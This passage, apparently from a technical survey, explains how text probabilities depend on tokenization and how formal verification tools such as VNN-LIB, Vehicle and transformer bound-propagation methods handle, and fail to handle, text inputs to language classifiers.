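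Approximating the sum is also hard in this setting. A formula with one solution gives a sum many times larger than a formula with none, so an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would be enough to decide whether a long formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

### Estimating the sum by sampling

Importance sampling is the usual way to estimate the sum. The model generates encodings of the given text at random, while a program blocks every token that would depart from the text. Blocking changes how often each encoding comes up, so the method divides each encoding's probability under the original model by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results. For "ab" in the example, the first token must be a or ab, so the method draws ab with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a, b with probability 0.375. A draw of ab gives the estimate 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4, and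 a draw of a, b gives 0.03 / 0.375 = 0.08. Over many draws, the average approaches the correct sum of 0.28, although each individual estimate is far from it.

*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a text by choosing encodings without the model and using the model only to score them. Scoring a finished sequence takes one run of the network, while generating it takes one run per token. The method builds an automaton of all encodings of the text and first takes every encoding that splits one canonical token in two, since these tend to be the most probable non-canonical ones. It then adds random encodings up to a maximum length, without repeating any, and sums the probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true value, because it includes only some of the encodings.

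They compared the two methods on question answering and translation, with 1,000 encodings per text. Both estimates left out the canonical encoding, whose probability is easy to add. Importance sampling gave a value below the new method's lower bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so those estimates were certainly too low. Importance sampling is correct on average, but it can give low estimates when a few encodings that it rarely draws have much of the probability. The new method was also between 1.4 and 36.5 times faster. The gap between its lower bound and the true sum is unknown.

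Using only the non-canonical probability to choose an answer usually lowered accuracy. On science questions, Gemma 3 27B chose correctly 93.4% of the time with canonical probabilities, 81.1% with the automaton method and 52.8% with importance sampling. For Llama 2 on medical questions, however, both methods were more accurate than the canonical probabilities.

### Restricting the model to canonical sequences

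The sum becomes a single term if the model can produce only canonical sequences. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira and colleagues compare the two restrictions mentioned earlier. The global version removes all non-canonical sequences and rescales the rest, while the local version blocks non-canonical tokens at each step. In the example, the only non-canonical sequence is a, b, so the canonical share Z is 0.97, and the global version gives "ab" probability 0.25 / 0.97, or about 0.258. The global version is the only restriction that preserves the ratios between the probabilities of canonical sequences.

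In the example, the local version forbids b after a and redistributes b's probability of 0.1 among the other three options. This raises the probability of "aa" from 0.09 to 0.1 but leaves "ab" at 0.25, whereas the global version raises both by 3%.

Vieira and colleagues prove that if the true distribution contains only canonical token sequences, the local and global versions both fit it at least as well as the original model does. The measured improvements are small. The table shows the average negative log probability, in bits, of a text's canonical encoding under Llama 3.1 8B.

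| Texts | Original model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news) | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| WikiText | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

The WikiText strings average about 295 characters, so the local version saves less than 0.01 bits per character. Summing over encodings saved 0.13 bits per byte, although on a different excerpt. A restricted model can't benefit from the non-canonical encodings to which the original model often assigns higher probability on such text. Vieira and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-2 models with the local restriction built in, and this saved at most 0.3 bits per string compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

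The local version adds little computation, and one run of the network gives a string's exact probability. To sample from the global version, one can run the original model repeatedly until its output is canonical. An estimated 38% of outputs from unprompted Llama 3.1 8B are canonical, so this takes 2.6 attempts on average. Computing a string's probability under the global version also requires Z, which Vieira and colleagues estimated from 2,000 samples.

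### Composing the model with a transducer

In *Transducing Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) generalise the sum over encodings without changing the model. They replace the decoder κ with any function f that a finite-state transducer computes, and define the probability of an output y as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that f maps to y. If f is the decoder, this is the sum over encodings. But f can also convert text to lower case, split it into words or translate DNA into amino acids.

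In the three-token example, suppose f decodes the tokens and then shortens every run of equal letters to one letter. The outputs "aab" and "abb" now count as "ab". The model produces them with probabilities 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of "ab" rises from 0.28 to 0.44.

Prefixes need more care than with a plain decoder, because later input can change earlier output. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use a transducer that rewrites "bad" as "ungood". The inputs "ba" and "bat" give outputs that start with "ba", but "bad" does not. To find the probability that the output starts with "ba", their algorithm adds the probability that the input is exactly "ba" to the probability that it starts with "ba" followed by any character except "d".

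They prove that the algorithm gives the exact answer whenever both parts have finitely many terms. This is guaranteed if the transducer has no loop that outputs nothing and every path reaches, within a limited number of steps, a state that either accepts any further input or allows only finitely many continuations. The transducer from tokens to bytes meets these conditions, but the one that splits text into words by the Penn Treebank's rules does not.

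Even a finite sum can have too many terms to add, so in practice the program drops improbable ones, and the prefix probability it computes is a lower bound. For converting tokens to bytes, the program was about as accurate as the older method that keeps K sequences, but it was slower because the older method exploits the simpler structure of decoding. At the strictest settings, some models could not finish all the test paragraphs.

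### What a bound on a probability refers to

A theorem might state that a model writes a certain text X with probability at most some number. Whether it is true depends on which of these definitions it uses. For the text "ab" in the example, they give:

| Definition | Probability of "ab" |
|---|---|
| Canonical encoding only, original model | 0.25 |
| Sum over all encodings | 0.28 |
| Canonical model, global version | 0.258 |
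| Canonical model, local version | 0.25 |
| Transducer that shortens runs of letters | 0.44 |

The bound "at most 0.26" holds for both canonical models but not for the sum. If a company runs the original model, its users see "ab" 28% of the time, and a proof about a canonical model does not apply to that model's output. For the proof to apply, the company has to run the restricted model with a correct test for canonical sequences.

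The transducer matters when X stands for more than one exact string. Someone who wants to prevent an insult probably also wants to prevent it in capitals or with a letter repeated. Psycholinguists face a similar choice when they use a model's word probabilities to predict how hard a sentence is to read. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should first state which units they are studying and then convert the model to those units, treating tokenization as an implementation detail. If the units are words, "Hale cited Levy" can be the same sequence whether one space or three come before "Levy". A theorem about the probability of X must also specify which strings count as X.

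Leaving out encodings can only lower the sum. The canonical probability, the automaton method and the shortened coverings therefore give lower bounds on a text's probability, but safety claims usually need upper bounds. A program that builds the covering step by step can compute an upper bound by adding the probabilities of the sequences it discards to the sum, because all continuations of a discarded sequence together are at most as probable as the sequence itself. The probability of a continuation given a prompt is one sum divided by another, so the program needs both lower and upper bounds. The ratio of two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

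## What verification tools accept as input, and why text does not fit

A user normally gives a verifier two files to prove something about a network, such as a bound on a probability. The first is the network itself, in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. The second is a query in VNN-LIB format that specifies which inputs to consider and what to look for in the outputs. A query can describe inputs only as arrays of numbers, so someone has to translate any claim about text into a claim about numbers before the verifier starts.

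### The two files

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph and stores its weights. Each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, to the results of earlier nodes. The values that pass between nodes are tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A vector of ten numbers has the shape [10], and a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has the shape [28, 28].

The network g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 − x, the earlier example for bound propagation, is small enough that a whole query fits here. The claim is that g(x) stays below 3.75 for every x between 0 and 1.

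```
1  (declare-network g
2    (declare-input X real [1])
3    (declare-output Y real [1]))
4  (assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
5  (assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
6  (assert (>= Y[0] 3.75))
```

Line 1 introduces a network called g, and the user specifies which ONNX file g stands for when starting the verifier. Lines 2 and 3 declare one input and one output, each a vector of one real number. Lines 4 and 5 restrict the input to the interval from 0 to 1. Indices start at zero, so X[0] is the first element, and the comparison sign comes before the two values it compares. Line 6 negates the claim because a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, and the verifier decides whether one exists. A complete file also starts with a line giving the language version.

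The largest value of g on this interval is 3, so no input satisfies all three assertions. The verifier returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which proves the claim. If line 6 had 2.9 instead of 3.75, the verifier could return "sat" with X[0] = 0 as a counterexample, since g(0) = 3.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 repaired

In version 1.0, a query consisted only of assertions like lines 4 to 6. By convention, names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. The format had no written grammar, and verifiers came to accept slightly different languages. A query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. It also had no types, so it was unclear whether values were real numbers or floating-point numbers.

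*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues set out its theory in May 2026. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, and a query can now refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs, and to values inside a network. Every variable has a type, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. For example, a user can compare 0.5 with a float32 variable but not with an int32 variable. The type "real" in the query above lets the verifier calculate with real numbers and ignore floating-point rounding.

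The semantics turns each query into a function that takes the networks and returns "true" if some input satisfies all the assertions, and "false" otherwise. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant, which checks that the grammar, the types and the semantics fit together. This makes it possible to prove a verifier correct, which would be useful because current verifiers make mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

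An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, but the meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on a network in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) quotes ONNX's entire explanation of the convolution operator: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of some other operators, the ONNX documentation refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX precisely, but it has not announced a release date.

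Roy and colleagues address this with a "network theory", which lists the information about a model format that VNN-LIB depends on: its numeric types and the values each type contains, its tensors and models, the function that each output of a model computes, and the meaning of comparison and arithmetic. The definition of VNN-LIB refers to these items without fixing them, so it applies to any model format that supplies them. When a new version of ONNX changes an operator, only the network theory has to change. To handle the type "real", Roy and colleagues replace the functions in a network theory with functions on the real numbers. This produces a second network theory, for which all the earlier definitions still work.

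This makes the semantics of VNN-LIB precise, but it does not define what an ONNX file means. Until the ONNX operators have a formal definition, any proof that a verifier is correct must rest on assumptions about them. In practice, a program's behaviour serves as the definition, as it does for tokenizers. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 checked each counterexample by running the network in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, and they concede that the verdict can depend on this choice in borderline cases.

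Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track included queries in that version, and four of the six in the extended track had queries only in that version. The tools could read most of these queries and fell back to version 1.0 when a query used something they did not support.

### What the definitions leave out

ONNX has a string type, so a model file can take text as input. It could also contain the tokenizer, since developers may add their own operators. But a VNN-LIB query can't describe a text input. A network theory provides only numeric types, and the grammar's only constants are numerals, so a query can't include the string "ab", let alone specify "any text without bb".

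Whole numbers are allowed, however. If the ONNX file includes the embedding lookup, a user can declare the input as ten token IDs:

`(declare-input T int64 [1,10])`

For the three-token tokenizer, the query can even exclude non-canonical sequences, in which ID 0 comes directly before ID 1. The following assertion does this for the first two positions:

`(assert (or (!= T[0,0] 0) (!= T[0,1] 1)))`

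Eight more assertions cover the other pairs of neighbours. So VNN-LIB 2.0 can express some properties of token sequences exactly, as long as the sequences have a fixed length.

The input length must be fixed because a shape in VNN-LIB is a list of numbers. ONNX lets a developer use a name such as N for a dimension of unknown size, but VNN-LIB does not. Verifying a claim about all prompts of up to 100 tokens therefore requires either 100 queries, one per length, or a model that pads every prompt to the same length.

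Fixed shapes also make it harder to compare two encodings of one text. In version 2.0, a query can declare two copies of the same network and check whether they can give different results, but both copies must have inputs of the same shape. Encoding "ab" as one token gives an input of length 1, and encoding it as two gives length 2, so such a query cannot directly check that a model gives both the same label.

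The assertions contain no quantifiers either. The only quantifier is in the question the verifier answers, "is there an input such that ...?". One can't state, for example, that for every non-canonical sequence there is a canonical one with the same text and the same label, because this claim combines "for every" with "there is". Decoding the sequence and encoding it again would avoid the second quantifier, but VNN-LIB has no strings and so can't define τ and κ.

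### Three encodings that fail

Even when a query can state which tokens it allows, they must usually be given to the verifier as a connected region of numbers. The three-token vocabulary shows why this is a problem. Let the tokens a, b and ab have the IDs 0, 1 and 2 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the one-dimensional embeddings −2, 1 and 2. Let the rest of the network compute f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, so the outputs for the three tokens are 2, 1 and 2. We want to prove the true statement that the output is at least 1.5 whenever the token is a or ab.

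One option is an interval of token IDs. The smallest interval that contains 0 and 2 also contains 1, the ID of b, for which the output is only 1. The verifier would report b as a counterexample, although the claim does not cover b. Renumbering the tokens would help with this claim, but some token is always in the middle, and a claim about the other two would then fail in the same way. In a real vocabulary, an interval that covers two related words can include thousands of unrelated tokens. If the verifier treats the ID as a real number, the interval also contains 0.5, which has no row in the embedding table.

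A more common choice is a one-hot vector, which has one position for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Here a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and ab is (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the lookup becomes an ordinary linear layer. To get a connected region that contains a and ab but not b, we relax the vector by keeping the second number at 0 and letting the other two be any numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1. But this region also contains (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is half a and half ab. No token has its embedding, 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0, but it makes the output 0, so the proof fails.

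One can forbid mixtures by requiring every number to be exactly 0 or 1. The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU does this by adding neurons to the network that produce a positive output if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the query rejects such inputs. This is exact, but the verifier then has to search through combinations of zeros and ones. The benchmark uses this method to turn logic puzzles into networks. These networks have at most 100 inputs, while ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would need 502,570 inputs.

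The remaining option is to check each case separately. The example has only two, so running the network on a and on ab proves the claim. But n positions allow |Δ|ⁿ sequences, which for ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary is about 10⁴⁷, far too many to run. Checking each case separately also makes the verifier nearly pointless, because each case is a single input and running the network on it gives the answer, apart from rounding issues.

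The interval and the relaxed vector never lead to a false proof, because both regions include all the allowed tokens. They can cause false alarms, because a counterexample found in either region gives information about the network but may not correspond to any text.

### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. Their smallest example is in effect a vocabulary with two tokens, "Yes" and "No", which a network receives as 0.0 and 1.0. A query can be written as "x = 0 or x = 1", but every additional value adds another "or" and makes verification take much more computation. Most people therefore write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits values such as 0.97 that mean neither "Yes" nor "No".

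To state the gap formally, they split the computation into parts. A function e turns a meaningful object, such as an email, into a vector of m numbers. The network f maps this vector to another one, and a function u turns the result into a meaningful object, such as the label "spam". The whole chain, u∘f∘e, applies e first and is part of a larger program π, such as one that moves spam out of the inbox. A proof about π needs three lemmas, one about a property Ξ of the network, one about a property Φ of the whole chain (the "solution"), and one about a property Ψ of the program.

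| Lemma | Statement | For a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Ξ(f) | Every vector in a region B gets a higher score for "spam" than for "not spam" |
| Link | For every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e) | If so, every email in a set S gets the label "spam" |
| Program | For every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(π(h)) | If so, no email in S reaches the inbox |

Network verifiers can prove the first lemma when the network is small enough. The third concerns ordinary software, for which formal methods have decades of experience. For text, the second is the one that lacks a proof. Here e is the tokenizer followed by the embedding lookup, e(s) = E(τ(s)), and the link holds if

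E(τ(s)) lies in B for every string s in S.

If S is a short list, one can check the statement by running the tokenizer on each string. If S is large or infinite, one must prove the statement from a complete definition of τ. The general scheme also assumes that e always returns m numbers, but the length of E(τ(s)) varies with the number of tokens in the text. If the system generates text instead of a label, u has to include the sampling program and the decoder κ.

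*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, explains why existing provers are poorly suited to this lemma. Network verifiers cannot reason about discrete objects or the arbitrary programs that e and u may contain. Proof assistants can, but the user would have to write Ξ by hand, and Ξ is a condition on numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. It can also be very long. With 100 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, a box around one input needs 819,200 bounds.

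### Declaring the embedding in Vehicle

Vehicle is a specification language that lets the user define e in the specification. A compiler then derives Ξ. Of the eight tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap.

In the main example, a network steers a car along a straight road. It receives the car's current and previous distance from the centre line, p₀ and p₁, and returns a change in velocity y. The distances are in metres, but the network expects numbers between 0 and 1, so the user declares a function that maps p to x = (p + 4)/8. The specification says that if both distances are at most 3.25 metres, then y + 2p₀ − p₁ must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. The compiler replaces each p with 8x − 4. The limits on the distances become 0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625, and one of the two ways to break the rule, y + 2p₀ − p₁ ≤ −1.25, becomes

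16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75.

The verifier receives only these new conditions, while an engineer can read and check the original in metres. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

The compiler must make this substitution because VNN-LIB has variables only for a network's inputs and outputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how the compiler treats each declared function as a set of equations and solves them for the user's variables. For instance, if the network's inputs are x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁, it finds a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁) and a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁). Compilation stops with an error if the compiler's algebra program can't solve the equations, or if the specification puts "for every" inside "there is" or the reverse.

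A user can currently declare a tokenizer this way only by listing cases. The core language has two types, truth values and tensors of numbers, and the list of topics in Vehicle's *Specification language* does not include strings. A user could represent characters by numbers, say c = 0 for "a" and c = 1 for "b". With the embeddings −2 and 1 from the example above, the network's input for a single character is x = −2 + 3c, and the compiler can solve this for c. But the equation also allows values such as c = 0.5, so the user has to add "c = 0 or c = 1", which lists the cases as in the Yes/No example.

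Strings of two characters are harder to handle because "ba" gives two embeddings but "ab" gives only one, and the type of a tensor in Vehicle includes its shape. Padding would make the shapes match, but the values would still depend on whether the merge rule applies, so the user would have to write out the result for each of the four strings. With longer strings and real merge lists, there would soon be too many cases to write out.

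Daggitt and colleagues instead say that Vehicle is not easily applied to language because the field lacks clear criteria for correctness. Many things people want from a chatbot do lack such criteria. But some claims about text are clear, such as "all these spellings get the same label", and for them the main obstacle is the missing definition of the tokenizer.

Vehicle can pass a verified property to Agda for use in a larger proof. It stores a hash of every network and dataset involved, so if someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the larger proof fails. A tool for text could use the same check, which should also cover the tokenizer's rules and settings.

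### Text in the verification competition

VNN-COMP had 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen et al.) and 30 in 2026. Most of the 2026 benchmarks concern images, controllers and other numerical data. One benchmark, ViT, includes two transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, but they classify small images, and the queries allow each pixel to change by 1/255. One of the new benchmarks, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, has no published description yet.

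Of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe, only safeNLP comes from text. It accounts for 1,080 of the competition's 3,618 problems. Its sentences come from two datasets, one of questions in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical queries. The task is to recognise the sentences that matter for safety, so that a chatbot can, for example, reliably disclose that it is a machine.

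Each problem in the safeNLP benchmark starts from a sentence and a set of variants with the same meaning. Some variants change characters or words, and others are rephrasings of the whole sentence by a language model called Vicuna. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converts each variant into a vector, which has 30 numbers in the benchmark. The problem uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the variants. The verifier has 20 seconds to show that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and about 4,000 parameters, assigns every point in this box to the right class.

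The verifier therefore receives 30 lower bounds and 30 upper bounds. The proof starts only after the text has passed through the tokenizer and Sentence-BERT, a transformer much larger than the classifier. The link lemma holds by construction for the variants the developers generated, because they ran each one through the same steps and drew the box around the results. A misspelling they did not generate can fall outside the box, in which case the proof does not cover it. The box can also contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning, and the proof then guarantees that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

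## Proofs about regions around word and sentence embeddings

Most researchers who verify language networks leave the tokenizer out of the proof. They run it once on a chosen text, look up the embeddings, and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every vector near them. This needs no general definition of τ, and the region is a ball or a box, which verifiers can handle. But almost none of the vectors in such a region correspond to a text. How much the proof shows about language therefore depends on how large a region the verifier can handle and which texts fall inside it.

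### Bounding a transformer

A text of n tokens enters the network as an n × m table X, in which each row is one token's embedding. The user picks some rows and a radius ε. The region contains every table in which the chosen rows lie within distance ε of their original values and the other rows stay the same. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) change one row at a time, which stands for one word. If the classifier originally answered "positive", the verifier has to show that the margin, which is the score for "positive" minus the highest other score, stays above zero throughout the region.

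The verifier bounds each nonlinear step by linear functions, as in the small examples earlier. It then works back from the margin to the input, substituting as it goes, until it has a guarantee of the form

margin ≥ w·x + b,

where x is the perturbed embedding. In a ball of radius ε around the original x₀, the right-hand side is at least w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖. How to measure ‖w‖ depends on how the user measures distance. If w = (3, −4), it is 7 when ε limits the change in each coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), 5 for ordinary Euclidean distance (ℓ2), and 4 when ε limits the sum of all the changes (ℓ1). With w·x₀ + b = 1, the proof would succeed up to a radius of about 0.14, 0.2 or 0.25. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. In a real network, w and b also change with ε, so programs find the largest provable radius by trying one value after another.

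Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit Shi and colleagues (2020) with the first verification method for transformers. Attention was the obstacle. A step like ReLU takes one number, but attention multiplies a query by a key, and both can depend on the perturbed word. Suppose q lies between q⁻ and q⁺, and k between k⁻ and k⁺. Shi and colleagues bound the product by two planes:

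k⁻q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁻ ≤ qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺.

The upper plane minus qk equals (k⁺ − k)(q − q⁻). Neither factor can be negative, so the plane is never below qk. A similar factorisation proves the lower bound.

For example, let x be a single perturbed coordinate between −1 and 1, and let q = 2 + x and k = 3 − x. Then q lies between 1 and 3, and k between 2 and 4. The upper plane is 4q + k − 4, which equals 7 + 3x and is at most 10. The lower plane is 2q + k − 2, which equals 5 + x and is at least 4. The true product qk is 6 + x − x², which ranges from 4 to 6.25.

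Another valid upper plane is k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻. Here it equals 2q + 3k − 6, or 7 − x, which is at most 8. Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also valid. Giving the first plane a weight of 1/4 and the second a weight of 3/4 cancels the x terms and leaves a constant upper bound of 7.

| Method | Lower bound on qk | Upper bound on qk |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 2 | 12 |
| Planes of Shi and colleagues | 4 | 10 |
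| Second upper plane | 4 | 8 |
| Best weighted average | 4 | 7 |
| True range | 4 | 6.25 |

Huang and colleagues point out that all these averages have the same mean distance from qk when q and k vary independently over their ranges, so mean distance gives no reason to prefer one. The difference appears only after substituting x. They therefore choose the weights for each proof by gradient descent, to raise the lower bound on the margin. Liu and colleagues derive the same family of planes by writing the smaller of two planes A and B as A − ReLU(A − B) and applying the known linear bounds for ReLU. Every choice of weights gives a sound bound, so the worst a poor search can do is make a proof fail.

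Softmax loosens the bounds further. Shi and colleagues split it into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each separately. Suppose one attention score s lies between 0 and 1 and the only other score is fixed at 0. The true weight, eˢ/(eˢ + 1), is between 0.5 and 0.73. With plain intervals, eˢ is between 1 and 2.72 and the reciprocal of the sum is between 0.27 and 0.5, so their product is between 0.27 and 1.36, although no softmax weight can exceed 1. Linear bounds on the parts are tighter, but they still lose some of the connection between the numerator and the denominator. *GaLileo*, a method from 2024, bounds softmax as one function of all its inputs. It certified radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues' program in similar time.

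*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives another set of softmax bounds. They proved robustness in more cases than the older linear bounds did, in tests on attention networks that classify handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues combined these softmax bounds with their own product bounds on a three-layer text classifier at a fixed radius. The softmax bounds alone raised the provable margin by 1.2% on average, the product bounds by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%.

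### Certified radii and running times

Huang and colleagues trained classifiers with one to three attention layers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They then perturbed one position at a time in 20 correctly classified texts from each dataset. The table shows the average radius they could certify.

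| Dataset | Layers | ℓ2, planes of Shi and colleagues | ℓ2, averaged planes | ℓ∞, averaged planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.0275 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.0173 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.0112 |
| SST | 1 | 0.466 | 0.468 | 0.0348 |
| SST | 2 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.0249 |
| SST | 3 | 0.271 | 0.279 | 0.0210 |

The new bounds are better than the old ones in more than 85% of cases, but the average gain is at most about 10%. Certified radii shrink as layers are added, partly because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer and perhaps also because deeper networks can be more sensitive. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, because a certified radius is only a lower limit on the true one. Checking a single radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older method, and finding the largest radius took about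 15 checks. Huang and colleagues left out tests that perturb more than three positions because the radii would have become too small to compare.

BuFFeT, the method of Liu and colleagues, appeared in May 2026 and covers larger models. They tested it on ten models, with 140 tasks for each. Five of the models classify Yelp reviews, with about 91% accuracy, and five classify SST reviews, with 81 to 83%. Each group has models with one, two, three and six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, plus TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The faster version of BuFFeT, r-BuFFeT, uses a fixed rule to pick one of the two planes for each product, while the other, o-BuFFeT, searches for the best weights.

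| SST model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 14.7 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

These are average times per task on two graphics processors. In return, o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. On one-layer models, the radii differed little or not at all. A tighter bound in one layer also tightens the input to every later layer, so deeper models should gain more. This is consistent with the smaller gains of Huang and colleagues, whose deepest model has three layers.

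A six-layer model that takes 16 minutes to verify for one word in one review is still far from a large language model, which has dozens of layers. The standard models are also easier to verify than ordinary transformers because their normalisation step leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would be another nonlinear operation to bound. All ten are classifiers, so the proofs concern one label and not a generated text.

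### Which texts lie inside the ball

Another token lies in the ball exactly when its embedding is within ε of the original token's embedding. One can test this by comparing the original token's row of the embedding table with every other row, which is quick even for 256,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues report radii but not the distances between embeddings. Their average ℓ∞ radius for the three-layer Yelp model is 0.0112, so in a typical case every coordinate of the new word's embedding would have to be within about 0.01 of the same coordinate in the original word's embedding.

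Liu and colleagues suggest that a certified radius rules out successful synonym attacks within the ball. That is true, but it helps only if the ball contains synonyms. They concede that the ball may contain few meaningful words and that applying their method directly to language may therefore have limited practical value.

The three-token vocabulary shows that a ball around an embedding may contain only one token. The tokens a, b and ab had the embeddings −2, 1 and 2, and the network computed |x|. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays at or above 1.5 near the token ab. This holds for every x from 1.5 to 2.5 but fails just below 1.5, so the largest radius is 0.5, and the only token in that range is ab itself. The proof covers infinitely many vectors but only one text, which we could have checked by running the network once. The token a also gives the output 2, but its embedding is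 at a distance of 4 from that of ab. A ball around ab large enough to include a would also include x = 0, where the output is 0, so no such ball can prove that the output is at least 1.5 for both tokens.

Words with close embeddings can also differ in meaning. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same sentences. If a ball around "good" included "bad", a successful proof would show that replacing "good" with "bad" doesn't change the sentiment classifier's label.

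The region fixes the number of rows, so an insertion or deletion that changes the number of tokens produces a table of a different shape, which lies outside every ball, however large. The number of tokens does not always change with the number of characters. Adding a "b" to "ba" gives "bab", which still has two tokens, b and ab, so the change moves one row by a distance of 4. Swapping the letters of "ab" gives "ba", which has two tokens instead of one. In a real text, a one-letter typing error can change the number of tokens or leave it the same. Many synonyms also differ in length, such as "film" and "motion picture".

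The same applies to non-canonical encodings whose length differs from that of the canonical one. Liu and colleagues list variations in tokenization among the threats that justify certifying robustness, but no ball around the canonical encoding of "ab" contains its other encoding.

### What a radius is good for

These objections concern the step from vectors to text. The proofs are sound for the stated region, up to floating-point rounding, and that is enough for some uses. Researchers can compare two verifiers by running both on the same model and regions, as Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do. Inputs such as sound recordings vary continuously, so a ball around one can contain many meaningful inputs. In sentiment analysis, the radii also tend to reflect how important each word is to the prediction. Better bounds on attention help with any region, including one built around real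 words, which is how Liu and colleagues propose using BuFFeT.

Comparing two models by their radii is riskier. If we double the embeddings in the example to −4, 2 and 4 and let the network compute |x|/2, every text gives the same output as before, but the largest radius around ab is now 1 instead of 0.5. A model can thus look twice as robust while behaving the same on every text. Dividing the radius by the distance to the nearest other token would avoid this, since it gives 0.5 in both versions.

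### Boxes around listed synonyms

One can list a word's synonyms and draw the region around them, instead of choosing a radius and hoping that it includes them. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods of this kind. Jia and colleagues (2019), for example, list the allowed substitutes for each word and use interval bounds to certify all combinations at once. Ten words with five substitutes each give six choices per position and about 60 million sentences, which a single proof can cover.

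The region at each position is a box that runs, in every coordinate, from the smallest to the largest value among the allowed words. This box can be much smaller than a ball that covers the same words. If a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its one synonym has (1, 0.1), the box between them has an area of 0.1. An ℓ∞ ball around the original word must have radius 1 to reach the synonym, so it is a square with an area of 4. The difference in volume is much larger in hundreds of dimensions.

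The box still contains vectors that don't correspond to any word, and it may contain words that are not on the list. In the three-token example, a box around b and ab runs from 1 to 2, and a verifier can prove that the output is at least 1 for both. A box around a and ab runs from −2 to 2 and fails at 0, as the mixture of their one-hot vectors did.

A proof for such boxes supports a claim about a set of texts, provided that every text in the set lies in its boxes. This is easy to show for most of the surveyed methods of this kind, because they use GloVe, which gives each whole word one vector. With a subword tokenizer, it requires an argument about τ, since running the tokenizer on 60 million sentences for every proof is not feasible. The argument is manageable if the splitting rule always puts a chunk boundary between words. Then replacing one word does not change the tokens of its neighbours,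 and one only has to encode each substitute separately. Substitutes with different numbers of tokens still need separate boxes.

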